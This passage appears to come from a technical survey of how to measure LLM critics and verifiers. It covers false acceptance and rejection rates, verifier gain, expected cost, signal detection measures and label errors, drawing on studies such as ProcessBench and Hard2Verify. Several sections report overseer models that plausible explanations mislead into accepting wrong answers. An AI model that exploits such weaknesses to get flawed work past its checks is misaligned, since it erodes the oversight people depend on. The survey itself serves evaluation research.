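| Dataset | FAR | FRR | FAR − FRR (points) | Bias (points) | Implied π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **SLAKE** | 68.2% | 12.4% | 55.8 | 16.5 | 64% |
| **VQA-RAD** | 73.6% | 15.7% | 57.9 | 23.0 | 57% |
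| **PathVQA** | 73.8% | 19.3% | 54.4 | 38.7 | 38% |
| **PMC-VQA** | 72.9% | 13.0% | 59.9 | 49.6 | 27% |
| **MedXpert-QA** | 76.1% | 19.9% | 56.3 | 54.2 | 23% |

The difference between the error rates is almost the same on all five datasets, but Bias more than triples from SLAKE to MedXpert-QA. The models answered fewer MedXpert-QA questions correctly, so there were more wrong answers to accept. The implied base rates average 42%, close to the 41.2% initial accuracy the paper reports for these models and datasets.

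This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. According to the original version, false acceptances grow faster than false rejections as verifiers become less accurate, because Bias rises with the verifier's overall error rate. In the revised version, a 10-point increase in overall error goes with a 12.3-point increase in Bias. But if FAR and FRR stayed at their averages and only the share of wrong answers grew, the same increase in error would raise Bias by about 16 points. The FAR rose by 3.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12). The acceptance bias is clear, since the FAR is more than 50 points above the FRR on every dataset, but there is much less evidence that it grows as verification gets harder.

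Bias can even have the opposite sign from the difference between the two error rates. The revised paper proposes MirageCheck, which has the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, look for that detail with both answers hidden, and then decide. On MedXpert-QA, this lowered the FAR to 42.2% but raised the FRR to 54.3%, so the verifier rejected correct answers at a higher rate than it accepted wrong ones. Bias was still 20.4 points toward acceptance because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Balanced accuracy on that dataset was 51.8%, barely better than chance, although MirageCheck improved it on the other four datasets.

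### Precision and verifier gain

Someone who receives an accepted solution wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the critic's precision, the correct items accepted divided by all items accepted:

precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FAR]

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* subtracts the solver's own accuracy, which is the base rate, to get what it calls verifier gain. This is the improvement from sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one, compared with taking the first. Writing *p* for the acceptance rate (the denominator above), the gain is:

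precision − π = π × (TPR − *p*) ÷ *p*

Since TPR − *p* equals (1 − π) × (TPR − FAR), and TPR − FAR is J, this becomes:

verifier gain = π(1 − π) × J ÷ *p*

| π | Critic | Acceptance rate | Precision | Verifier gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0.9** | L | 89.5% | 95.5% | +5.5 |
| | E | 74.0% | 97.3% | +7.3 |
| **0.1** | L | 45.5% | 20.9% | +10.9 |
| | E | 26.0% | 30.8% | +20.8 |

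E has the same J at both base rates, but an item it accepts is almost certainly correct when π = 0.9 and probably flawed when π = 0.1. A high base rate also limits the gain, since even a perfect critic could add only 10 points at π = 0.9.

The base rate changes each critic's precision but not the ranking of critics by precision. Dividing the formula through by TPR shows that, at any given π, precision depends only on FAR ÷ TPR, and a lower ratio gives higher precision. The ratio is 0.42 for L and 0.25 for E, so E has the higher precision at every base rate.

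A critic with a lower J can still have a much higher gain. For example, a strict critic with a FAR of 1% and an FRR of 60% has a J of only 0.39, but at π = 0.1 its precision is 82%, against 31% for E. However, it accepts only about 1 solution in 20, so the solver has to make many more attempts.

Verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts, so it ignores how many are needed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested its predictions on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with a limit of three to ten attempts and the last attempt kept if the verifier accepted none. Predicted and actual gains were more strongly correlated at ten attempts than at three. Even ten attempts can be too few for a strict critic. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being correct, the final answer after up to ten attempts is correct about 36% of the time with the strict critic, far below its 82% precision, and 29% of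 the time with E.

Verifier gain also overstates the improvement when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 10% of the time on the hard half. Pooling all its solutions gives π = 0.5, a precision of 80% for E and a gain of 30 points. But if we sample until E accepts a solution, that solution is correct 97.3% of the time on the easy problems and 30.8% of the time on the hard ones, which averages to 64%, a gain of only 14 points. The pooled figure is higher because most of the accepted solutions come from easy problems, whereas in use each problem counts equally. This is consistent with the paper's description of verifier gain as a bound on the possible improvement, but the strong correlation does not show that the predicted gains are the right size.

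The paper uses the measure to compare verifiers from the solver's model family with verifiers from other families. The formula helps show whether a difference in gain between them comes from J, the acceptance rate or the solver's accuracy.

### Expected cost

Precision describes only accepted items. To judge all of a critic's verdicts, evaluators can set a cost for each kind of error and calculate the average cost per item:

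expected cost = C_FA × (1 − π) × FAR + C_FR × π × FRR

C_FA is the cost of one false acceptance and C_FR the cost of one false rejection. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* shows that familiar scores are special cases of the expected cost. Setting both costs to 1 gives the ordinary error rate. Setting C_FA to 1 ÷ [2(1 − π)] and C_FR to 1 ÷ (2π) gives the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy.

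*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) objects to the second choice because the misclassification costs then depend on how common each class is. It argues that balanced accuracy and MCC therefore rank some classifiers wrongly, whereas accuracy ranks them correctly for problems where its costs apply. The two papers do not really conflict, because balanced accuracy corresponds to a definite pair of costs on any one test set, but those costs change when the class proportions change.

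The next table sets the cost of a false rejection at 1.

| | π = 0.9, C_FA = 1 | π = 0.9, C_FA = 10 | π = 0.5, C_FA = 1 | π = 0.5, C_FA = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Critic L** | 0.085 | 0.445 | 0.225 | 2.025 |
| **Critic E** | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| **Accept everything** | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| **Reject everything** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At π = 0.9, L does less total harm than E if the two errors are equally harmful, but E is better once a false acceptance is more than 6.75 times as harmful as a false rejection. When half the items are flawed, the break-even ratio is 0.75. In the last column, neither critic is worth using, because one in five of the items E accepts is flawed and each of those does as much harm as ten false rejections.

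Evaluators seldom know exactly how bad each kind of error is, but a range is often enough. To choose between L and E at π = 0.9, they only have to decide whether a false acceptance is more or less than about seven times as bad as a false rejection. *Verification Mirage* takes a less formal approach. It uses the FAR as its main measure of direction, because endorsing a wrong medical answer is the more dangerous mistake, and reports balanced accuracy to check that a lower FAR has not come with too many false rejections. It states that this comparison does not assume the two errors are equally bad.

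The formula can use a base rate other than the test set's. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, recommends expected cost over balanced accuracy in some applications because evaluators can enter the class proportions they expect in use. If a critic was tested on an evenly split set but will screen work that is 90% correct, the calculation should use π = 0.9. This assumes that FAR and FRR will stay the same on the new work.

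### Working backwards from a score

Every score in this section can be calculated from FAR, FRR and π, though expected cost also requires the two costs. A single score is usually not enough to recover all three quantities. For example, on an evenly split set, a precision of 80% could come from E or from a critic with a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 60%. Chicco and colleagues make the same point about MCC and J, and say that neither can be as informative as the full table of outcomes.

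Some combinations of scores are enough to recover both error rates. If a paper gives J or balanced accuracy, the base rate π and the share of items the critic accepted, then FAR = acceptance rate − π × J. For L at π = 0.9, the FAR is 0.895 − 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.40, and the FRR is 1 − 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.05. If the paper gives MCC instead of the acceptance rate, two different pairs of error rates can fit the scores. At π = 0.5, for example, a J of 0.55 and an MCC of 0.59 fit both L and a critic with L's error rates swapped.

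## Leaning towards acceptance versus failing to see the flaw

A critic's two error rates do not show whether it is too willing to accept or fails to see the flaws. Signal detection theory is meant to separate these two explanations using two numbers, the sensitivity index d′ and the criterion c.

### Evidence and a threshold

The theory assumes that reading a solution gives the critic some amount of evidence, on a single scale, that the solution is correct. Correct solutions usually produce more evidence than flawed ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct solutions look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The critic accepts every solution whose evidence is above a threshold.

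In the standard version, the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, one for correct items and one for flawed items. The unit is their standard deviation, and zero is halfway between the two peaks. The correct items peak at +d′/2, the flawed items peak at −d′/2, and the threshold is at c. TPR is the share of the correct curve above the threshold, and FAR is the share of the flawed curve above it.

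To get d′ and c from the two rates, let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.40) is −0.25. The positions of the curves imply that z(TPR) = d′/2 − c and z(FAR) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives d′, and adding them gives c:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FAR)]

A d′ of 0 means the critic cannot tell correct items from flawed ones at all. The critic accepts on less evidence than the midpoint when c is negative and requires more when c is positive.

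| | TPR | FAR | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Critic L** | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 | 77.5% |
| **Critic E** | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| **Typical feedback validator** | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 | 60.5% |
| **Minority veto** | 95.5% | 69.1% | 1.20 | −1.10 | 63.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 | 68.7% |

E has the higher balanced accuracy, even though L has the higher d′. Under this model, L separates correct from flawed items slightly better, but its lenient threshold cancels that advantage. If we could move L's threshold to the midpoint, both of its error rates would be about 17%, lower than E's 20%. If we have to use the critics as they are, L's higher d′ is a poor reason to choose it.

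The sign of c adds nothing to a comparison of the two error rates, because c is negative exactly when FAR is higher than FRR. Every critic with an acceptance bias therefore has a negative c, whatever the cause of the bias. The useful information is in the size of d′ and in how d′ and c change when something about the critic or its prompt changes.

### The programming-feedback validators

The last three rows of the table use the rates published by Jain and colleagues. The typical validator and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same d′. Gemini catches more than twice as much of the invalid feedback because it is stricter, not because it is better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

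The typical validator's row uses the paper's rounded bounds (a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%), not one model's results. A validator with a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 25% would have a d′ of 1.38, and one with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 15% would have a d′ of 0.71. Sampling noise adds a margin of roughly 0.13 to each d′. Some of the validators may therefore be noticeably better or worse than Gemini at detecting the flaws.

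A lean towards acceptance is only part of the problem. With a d′ of 1.08 and a threshold at the midpoint, a validator would still accept about 30% of the invalid feedback and reject about 30% of the valid feedback. The lenient threshold accounts for the rise in accepted invalid feedback from about 30% to 75%.

### Experiments that change the leaning

Experiments that keep the items fixed and vary another factor are more informative than a single pair of error rates. If only the critic's threshold moves, one error rate rises and the other falls, whereas if only its ability to tell the items apart changes, both rates usually move in the same direction. This check does not assume bell-curve distributions.

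In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about images. The judges saw each answer alone and then with an explanation that supported it. With a plain explanation, the average FAR rose from 57.6% to 70.3% and the average FRR fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. The average c fell by 0.39, while d′ showed no clear change. Accuracy dropped by less than two points, so reporting accuracy alone would hide most of the effect.

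The smallest judge, Qwen3-VL-2B, is an extreme case. It rejected 61% of the correct answers without explanations and accepted 73% of the wrong ones with them. By the formulas above, its c fell from +0.35 to −0.66, but its d′ was below 0.2 in both conditions. It could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the explanations only changed which error it tended to make. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected more wrong answers when they were given explanations.

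A shift in c can mean that the judges lowered their standards or that the explanations made every answer, right or wrong, look better supported. Error rates alone can't distinguish the two, because moving the curves for right and wrong answers up by the same amount has the same effect as moving the threshold down. The results suggest that the explanations made answers look better supported. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was attached, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty filler. A slightly lower threshold should have changed mostly the borderline verdicts.

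A critic's earlier work can have a similar effect. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three open-weight models on ProcessBench solutions, using five prompt wordings. In one condition, the context already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. This lowered the FRR (which they call the false-alarm rate) in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length. Compared with no earlier exchange, c moved towards acceptance in all 15 combinations. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of these shifts were significant, but no change in d′ was.

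The test for d′ was weaker, however, because d′ is a difference between two z values and c is half their sum. When the two classes are sampled independently, the standard error of a change in d′ is therefore twice that of a change in c. The estimated change in d′ was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, so the models may also have become slightly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They did not become lenient in absolute terms. Ministral-3-14B rejected 69% of the correct solutions before the change and 63% after. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had also excluded two Gemma models that did not respond to changes in framing, and one of those showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

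Longer accounts of the work can also make critics harsher. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each of the 19 tasks had one recommendation that met all of the user's criteria and one that broke a single criterion. The models could always see the review that exposed the problem. The experiment varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked, and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. Three runs of each combination produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

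Chen and colleagues count rejecting a bad recommendation as a hit. Their d′ is the same as the one used here, but their c has the opposite sign. The table gives their pooled results for unlabelled reviews with the sign of c reversed, so a positive c means a leaning towards rejection.

| Assistant's account | Accuracy | FAR | FRR | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | 80% | 1% | 39% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
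| **Concise** | 75% | 1% | 50% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| **Detailed** | 70% | 0% | 60% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| **Detailed, plus a claim to have re-checked** | 70% | 0% | 60% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

Qwen3-Next-80B's FRR rose the most, from 58% with no account to 96% with the longest. Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 22% to 30%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 26% to 37%. Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds, but the FRR of the three open-weight models still rose as the accounts grew longer.

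Explanations led to more acceptance in one study and more rejection in the other. One likely reason is that the restaurant overseers had the decisive evidence in front of them as text, while the image judges had to find it in a picture. The overseers missed almost nothing even without an explanation, so their FAR had little room to rise or fall. The image judges, on average, missed most of the wrong answers from the start.

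The best evidence that the two quantities can vary separately comes from a different kind of decision. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurately models decide when to act, for example by calling a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

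Dong and colleagues deliberately moved the threshold in four models. They altered the models' internal activations to make them say "Yes" more readily, then trained the original models to imitate the altered copies. On six outside benchmarks, c moved towards acting in all 23 of the model-benchmark pairs they could score. A measure of discrimination that does not depend on the threshold changed by no more than 0.02 on the five benchmarks where they could compute it. Balanced accuracy rose wherever a model had been too reluctant to act, and fell or showed no clear change where a model had already been too ready. The models were deciding whether to act rather than judging solutions, but a critic's yes-or-no verdict has the same form.

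### Where d′ and c can mislead

z(0) and z(1) are infinite, so researchers adjust rates of 0% and 100% before using the formulas. Chen and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. With detailed accounts, the overseers rejected all of the roughly 285 bad recommendations in the unlabelled condition. The correction turns this 100% into 285.5 ÷ 286, or 99.8%, which gives the published d′ of about 2.66. With ten times as many verdicts and still no misses, the same behavior would have given a d′ of about 3.3.

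Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole drop in accuracy came from a shift in the criterion. They have strong evidence that false rejections increased and that misses did not. Their evidence that d′ stayed flat is much weaker, because the value of d′ depends on whether the overseers missed four bad recommendations or none.

The formulas assume that evidence varies as much among flawed items as among correct ones. This could easily be false, since some flaws are blatant and others are subtle. If the evidence for flawed items varied 1.37 times as much as the evidence for correct ones, L and E could be the same critic at two thresholds. If the ratio were larger, E would be the better discriminator, although its d′ is lower. One pair of error rates is not enough to determine the ratio, because for any ratio there is a pair of curves that produces exactly those rates.

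A critic may simply find an error or fail to find one, rather than apply a single threshold. Suppose 78% of the invalid programming feedback looked exactly like valid feedback to a validator. If the validator accepted 96% of the feedback that looked valid and rejected all the other invalid feedback, its TPR would be 96% and its TNR 25%, the same as the typical validator's. The formula would still give a c of −1.21, although the validator's problem would be that it couldn't see most of the flaws.

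The two explanations predict different results if the validator becomes stricter. Suppose its TPR falls to Gemini's 83.8%. If the standard model is right, the validator's TNR should rise to about 54%. If the validator cannot detect most of the flaws, its TNR should rise only to about 35%, because the extra rejections would fall on valid and invalid feedback alike. Gemini's actual TNR is close to the first prediction, but Gemini is a different model and may detect different flaws. The invalid items that all 14 validators missed suggest that these models could not detect some flaws.

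Other results fit poorly with a smooth scale and one threshold. Dong and colleagues wrote questions in which a simple rule determines how much an action would help or harm. The models' rate of answering "Yes" jumped near the boundary between harm and help but was nearly flat on either side, so strong evidence had little more effect than weak evidence. In the restaurant study, when reviews were unlabelled, the overseer explained about 60% of its false rejections by saying it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. That is more like a rule to reject anything unverifiable than a high threshold for quality.

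**A moving midpoint.** The zero point of c is halfway between the two groups of items, so it shifts if the items change. Suppose E is tested on a new set with equally clear correct solutions but subtler flaws, and its FAR rises from 20% to 50%. Its d′ falls to 0.84 and c goes from 0 to −0.42. E now appears to lean towards acceptance, but its threshold has not moved, and it still rejects 20% of the correct items. When two test sets differ, a higher FAR with an unchanged FRR points to harder flaws rather than a more lenient threshold. Dong and colleagues make the related point that criteria estimated from ordinary yes-or-no labels cannot be compared across benchmarks, because they depend on the mix of examples.

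A model may favor "Yes" or "No" whatever the question means. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the wording, for example by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake. Four of the 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mostly because they preferred to answer "No". A critic could be tested the same way, by asking in one prompt whether a solution is correct and in another whether it contains an error.

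### What several thresholds add

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the TPR and FAR a critic reaches at each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the equal-width bell curves were right, L's AUC would be 0.91 and E's 0.88, but each value is extrapolated from a single point on the curve.

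Evaluators need scores with several levels to measure the curve. A four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" gives three thresholds, and so three points on the curve. Evaluators can also collect repeated verdicts on each item and use the share of acceptances as its score. If both distributions are bell curves, plotting z(TPR) against z(FAR) gives a straight line whose slope is the spread of the flawed items divided by the spread of the correct ones. A slope of 1 supports the formulas above, and a clearly bent line means the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

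*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured such curves for three small language models. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, divided into 20 levels. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, typically between 0.52 and 0.84, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

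Cacioli planned to test whether temperature acts as a pure threshold, changing c but not discrimination, and found that it changed both. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the AUC of the base version of Llama-3-8B from 0.751 to 0.857 on one question set and moved its c from −2.51 to −1.43. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the higher AUC did not come from greater knowledge. Higher temperatures changed the answers and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate.

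These models were answering questions, not judging solutions, so the slopes may not apply to critics. A critic also reads the same solution at every temperature. But its reasoning still varies from run to run, so changing the temperature may do more than move its threshold.

Asking a critic to be stricter does not work reliably. When Cai and colleagues told judges to be conservative about accepting answers that came with persuasive explanations, Gemma 3-12B rejected 22.7 points more of the wrong answers, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected 1.0 point fewer. In Cacioli's study, prompts that asked for more or less caution did not produce a graded shift in the criterion c, and the cautious prompt also lowered sensitivity.

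Stated confidence is a better guide to false rejections for some critics than for others. In the restaurant study, gemma-3-27b's stated confidence averaged 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 91.3 when it rightly accepted one. Overruling its less confident rejections would probably recover some good recommendations. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9, so a confidence cut-off could do almost nothing to reduce its false rejections.

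### When the critic can guess the base rate

A critic that knows most items are correct has a good reason to accept more readily, so its FAR and FRR can depend on the base rate π after all. At a point *x* on the evidence scale, the odds that an item is correct are π ÷ (1 − π) × e^(d′*x*). To be as accurate as possible, the critic should accept whenever these odds are above 1, which puts its threshold at:

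c = ln[(1 − π) ÷ π] ÷ d′

For Critic E at π = 0.9, this gives a c of −1.31. Its FAR would rise from 20% to 68% and its FRR would fall to 1.6%, but its accuracy would improve from 80% to 92%. At π = 0.1, its FAR would be 1.6% and its FRR 68%. The same critic could therefore show a strong acceptance bias on one test set and a strong rejection bias on another, with no change in its ability to detect flaws.

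A validator with a d′ of 1.08 that used the base rate of about 92.5% valid programming feedback to maximise its accuracy would have a c of about −2.3 and would accept 96% of the invalid items. The typical validator's c of −1.21 is less lenient. Its leaning towards acceptance may come partly from a reasonable expectation that most feedback is sound, although the prompt gave no base rate and described the feedback as a teaching assistant's work that might be invalid.

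Prompts can hint at a base rate without giving a number. Chen and colleagues told their overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may help explain why the overseers rejected so much good work even without an account. Worked examples may be a stronger hint. When Ahmad and colleagues' prompt had three "Yes" verdicts among its four examples instead of one, the judge's c on NExT-QA fell from −0.16 to −1.12, while its d′ fell only from 0.94 to 0.84.

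One result does not fit this explanation. If critics treated earlier errors as a sign that errors were common, they should reject more after finding one. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, Ministral-3-14B's FRR was instead 4 to 6 points lower after an exchange about a faulty solution than after one about a correct solution. The faulty solutions also differed from the correct ones in other ways, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the expected base rate.

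None of these studies told critics different base rates for the same items, which would directly test whether the leaning towards acceptance depends on the share of correct items a critic expects. If FAR rose and FRR fell as the stated share increased, at least part of the leaning would depend on that expectation.

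## What counts as flawed, and whether steps or whole solutions are judged

Every error rate so far depends on items having been sorted into correct and flawed before the critic runs. Whoever sorts them has to decide what counts as a flaw and whether an "item" is one step or a whole solution. These choices set the base rate π. They can also change a critic's FAR and FRR, and even which of the two is higher.

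### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for errors in the reasoning. In the Omni-MATH subset, they found errors in 259 of the 500 solutions with right answers, or 51.8%. The subset therefore has 241 correct solutions and 759 flawed ones, so π is 50% if we label by final answer and 24.1% if we label by reasoning.

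Imagine two critics that never make a mistake at their own job. One judges the reasoning, and the other checks only the final answer. If we score each critic against the other's kind of label, both seem to make many errors:

| Subset | π by reasoning | FRR of the reasoning critic, scored by final answers | FAR of the answer critic, scored by reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GSM8K** | 48.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
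| **MATH** | 40.6% | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| **OlympiadBench** | 33.9% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| **Omni-MATH** | 24.1% | 51.8% | 34.1% |

The reasoning critic looks biased toward rejection and the answer critic toward acceptance. Both biases seem to grow as problems get harder, because more of the correct answers come from faulty reasoning. Each critic's other error rate is 0%, since Zheng and colleagues discarded the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but no error the annotators could find.

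Many studies, including the one by Zhou and colleagues described at the start, label solutions by their final answer. When a critic in such a study rejects a right answer because of bad reasoning, the rejection adds to the FRR and makes any acceptance bias look smaller. The size of this effect depends on the problems and on the models that wrote the solutions. The 51.8% figure comes from open-weight models from 2024 on Olympiad-level problems.

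Expert labels depend on rules too. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution from ProcessBench if no three of five annotators agreed on it, which removed about 30% of solutions. For a flawed solution, agreeing meant naming the same first wrong step, so three experts who all saw a flaw could still disagree. The first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The discards therefore probably included more flawed solutions than correct ones, and the flaws that remained were probably the clearer ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards may bias the benchmark and that some labels may still be wrong.

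### What wrong labels do to the two rates

Let *a* be the share of items labelled correct that are really flawed, and *b* the share of items labelled flawed that are really correct. If the critic's verdict depends only on what an item really is, then:

measured FRR = (1 − *a*) × FRR + *a* × (1 − FAR)

measured FAR = (1 − *b*) × FAR + *b* × (1 − FRR)

The first formula holds because the items labelled correct include some with hidden flaws. The critic rejects the truly correct items at its FRR and the flawed ones at its TNR, and evaluators count both as false rejections. For the perfect reasoning critic on Omni-MATH, *a* is 0.518 and everything else is zero, which gives a measured FRR of 51.8%.

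It follows that measured J equals (1 − *a* − *b*) × J, so label errors of this kind make a better-than-chance critic look worse overall. They don't affect the two rates equally, though, and *a* and *b* depend on the base rate. Suppose the labellers pass 5% of the flawed items and make no other mistakes. FAR is then unaffected, at 20% for Critic E and 40% for Critic L, but FRR is not:

| True π | Share of "correct" labels that are wrong (*a*) | Measured FRR of E (true 20%) | Measured FRR of L (true 5%) |
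| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0.9** | 0.6% | 20.3% | 5.3% |
| **0.5** | 4.8% | 22.9% | 7.6% |
| **0.1** | 31.0% | 38.6% | 22.1% |

FAR and FRR are independent of the base rate only if the labels are right. When most items are flawed and the labelling misses even a small share of the flaws, the missed ones make up a large part of the few items labelled correct. At π = 0.1, E seems biased toward rejection, and the gap between L's two error rates shrinks from 35 points to 18.

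Critics and labellers may also miss the same flaws, which breaks the assumption behind the formulas. The measured FRR then rises by less, but the measured FAR is lower than the true one because the flaws the labellers caught are the easier ones.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* shows how common missed flaws can be. The paper tests critics that reject a proof if any of several checks finds an error. Its test sets include IMO-GradingBench, a collection of human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. The authors reviewed a sample of the proofs that the graders had passed and the critics had rejected:

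| Critic | Rejections reviewed | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | No valid objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| **GPT-5** | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

GPT-5-mini had a measured FRR of 15.0% and a FAR of 18.4%, so its errors look nearly balanced. If half of its supposed false rejections were justified, its FRR would be about 8%. If the minor errors also counted as flaws, its FRR would be about 3%. Its FAR would also fall somewhat, because the relabelled proofs would add correct rejections to the flawed class.

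These samples are small, and the reviewers had developed the method they were checking. They also reviewed only one kind of disagreement, so the review could only make the critics look better. A flawed proof that both the graders and the critic accepted would still count as a correct acceptance.

In fact-checking, *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) searched more widely for wrong labels, looking wherever at least one model disagreed with the human label. Five of its authors then checked the models' reasoning by hand, corrected the wrong labels, and put the ambiguous examples in a separate set. They would still have missed any wrong label that every model agreed with.

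Evaluators sometimes know that their labels are incomplete. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had disclosed when posting revised versions. The papers may contain other errors, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their count of false alarms as an upper limit.

Even with careful labels, the critic and the labellers may apply different standards. *Pessimistic Verification* counts an IMO-GradingBench proof as correct only if it earned all 7 points, but its prompt tells the critic to accept proofs whose only faults are minor and easily fixed. A critic that follows this instruction could accept a 6-point proof, which would count as a false acceptance. The paper uses the same prompt on Hard2Verify, whose annotators had to document every error "no matter how minor".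 Some of the measured FAR may therefore come from the prompt.

### From steps to whole responses

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025, has a label for every step of its responses to 80 problems from ten competitions. Fifty-two annotators graded the responses over four rounds. Of the 1,860 steps, 1,080 are correct and 780 are flawed. A response counts as correct only if every step is correct.

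The base rate of correctness is therefore 58% for steps but only about 21% for responses, based on the earlier estimate that 42 of the 200 responses are correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

The step labels follow a strict rule under which a step that relies on an earlier error is incorrect, even if its own logic is fine. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about audio, is less strict. A step after the error can still be correct if it only restates the current reasoning, but not if it uses the error to advance the argument.

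This choice can have a large effect on a critic's FAR. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and every later step relies on the mistake. Seven steps are flawed under the strict rule, but only one is if only new errors count. A critic that flagged only step 4 would have a FAR of 86% under the strict rule and 0% under the other. The Hard2Verify prompt explains the strict rule to the critics, which should reduce this problem, though some critics may not follow it. ProcessBench avoids the problem by asking only for the first wrong step.

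In the main experiment, Pandit and colleagues had each critic give a verdict on every step, then counted a response as rejected if the critic had flagged any of its steps. They could therefore score the same verdicts in two ways:

| Critic | FRR per step | FAR per step | FRR per response | FAR per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-5** | 5.6% | 21.3% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 11.9% | 21.4% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
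| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 2.5% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B** | 10.5% | 77.9% | 44.4% | 22.0% |

GPT-5's TPR falls from 94.35% per step to 85.71% per response, while its TNR rises from 78.72% to 93.67%. The change is larger for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, whose TPR falls from 89.50% to 55.56% and whose TNR rises from 22.14% to 78.05%. Both critics are biased toward acceptance when we count steps and toward rejection when we count responses.

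All 29 critics in the study have an acceptance bias at the step level. At the response level, 21 still do, but GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five of the six process reward models have the opposite bias. Pandit and colleagues conclude that current verifiers are too generous. Their response-level results support this for most of the critics, but not for the strongest ones.

The rates for the Qwen reward model are consistent with a sample of only 18 correct responses and 82 flawed ones, probably because Pandit and colleagues used the other 100 responses to set its threshold. With so few correct responses, any single reversal could be partly luck.

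The reason for the reversal is that a single flagged step rejects the whole response. If the verdicts on different steps are independent, a response with *n* correct steps and no flawed ones has:

response FRR = 1 − (1 − step FRR)ⁿ

A response with *k* correct steps and *m* flawed ones has:

response FAR = (1 − step FRR)ᵏ × (step FAR)ᵐ

If a critic rejects a response whenever it flags any step, each additional step in a sound response is another chance to reject it wrongly. The critic accepts a flawed response only if it misses every flawed step and flags none of the correct ones.

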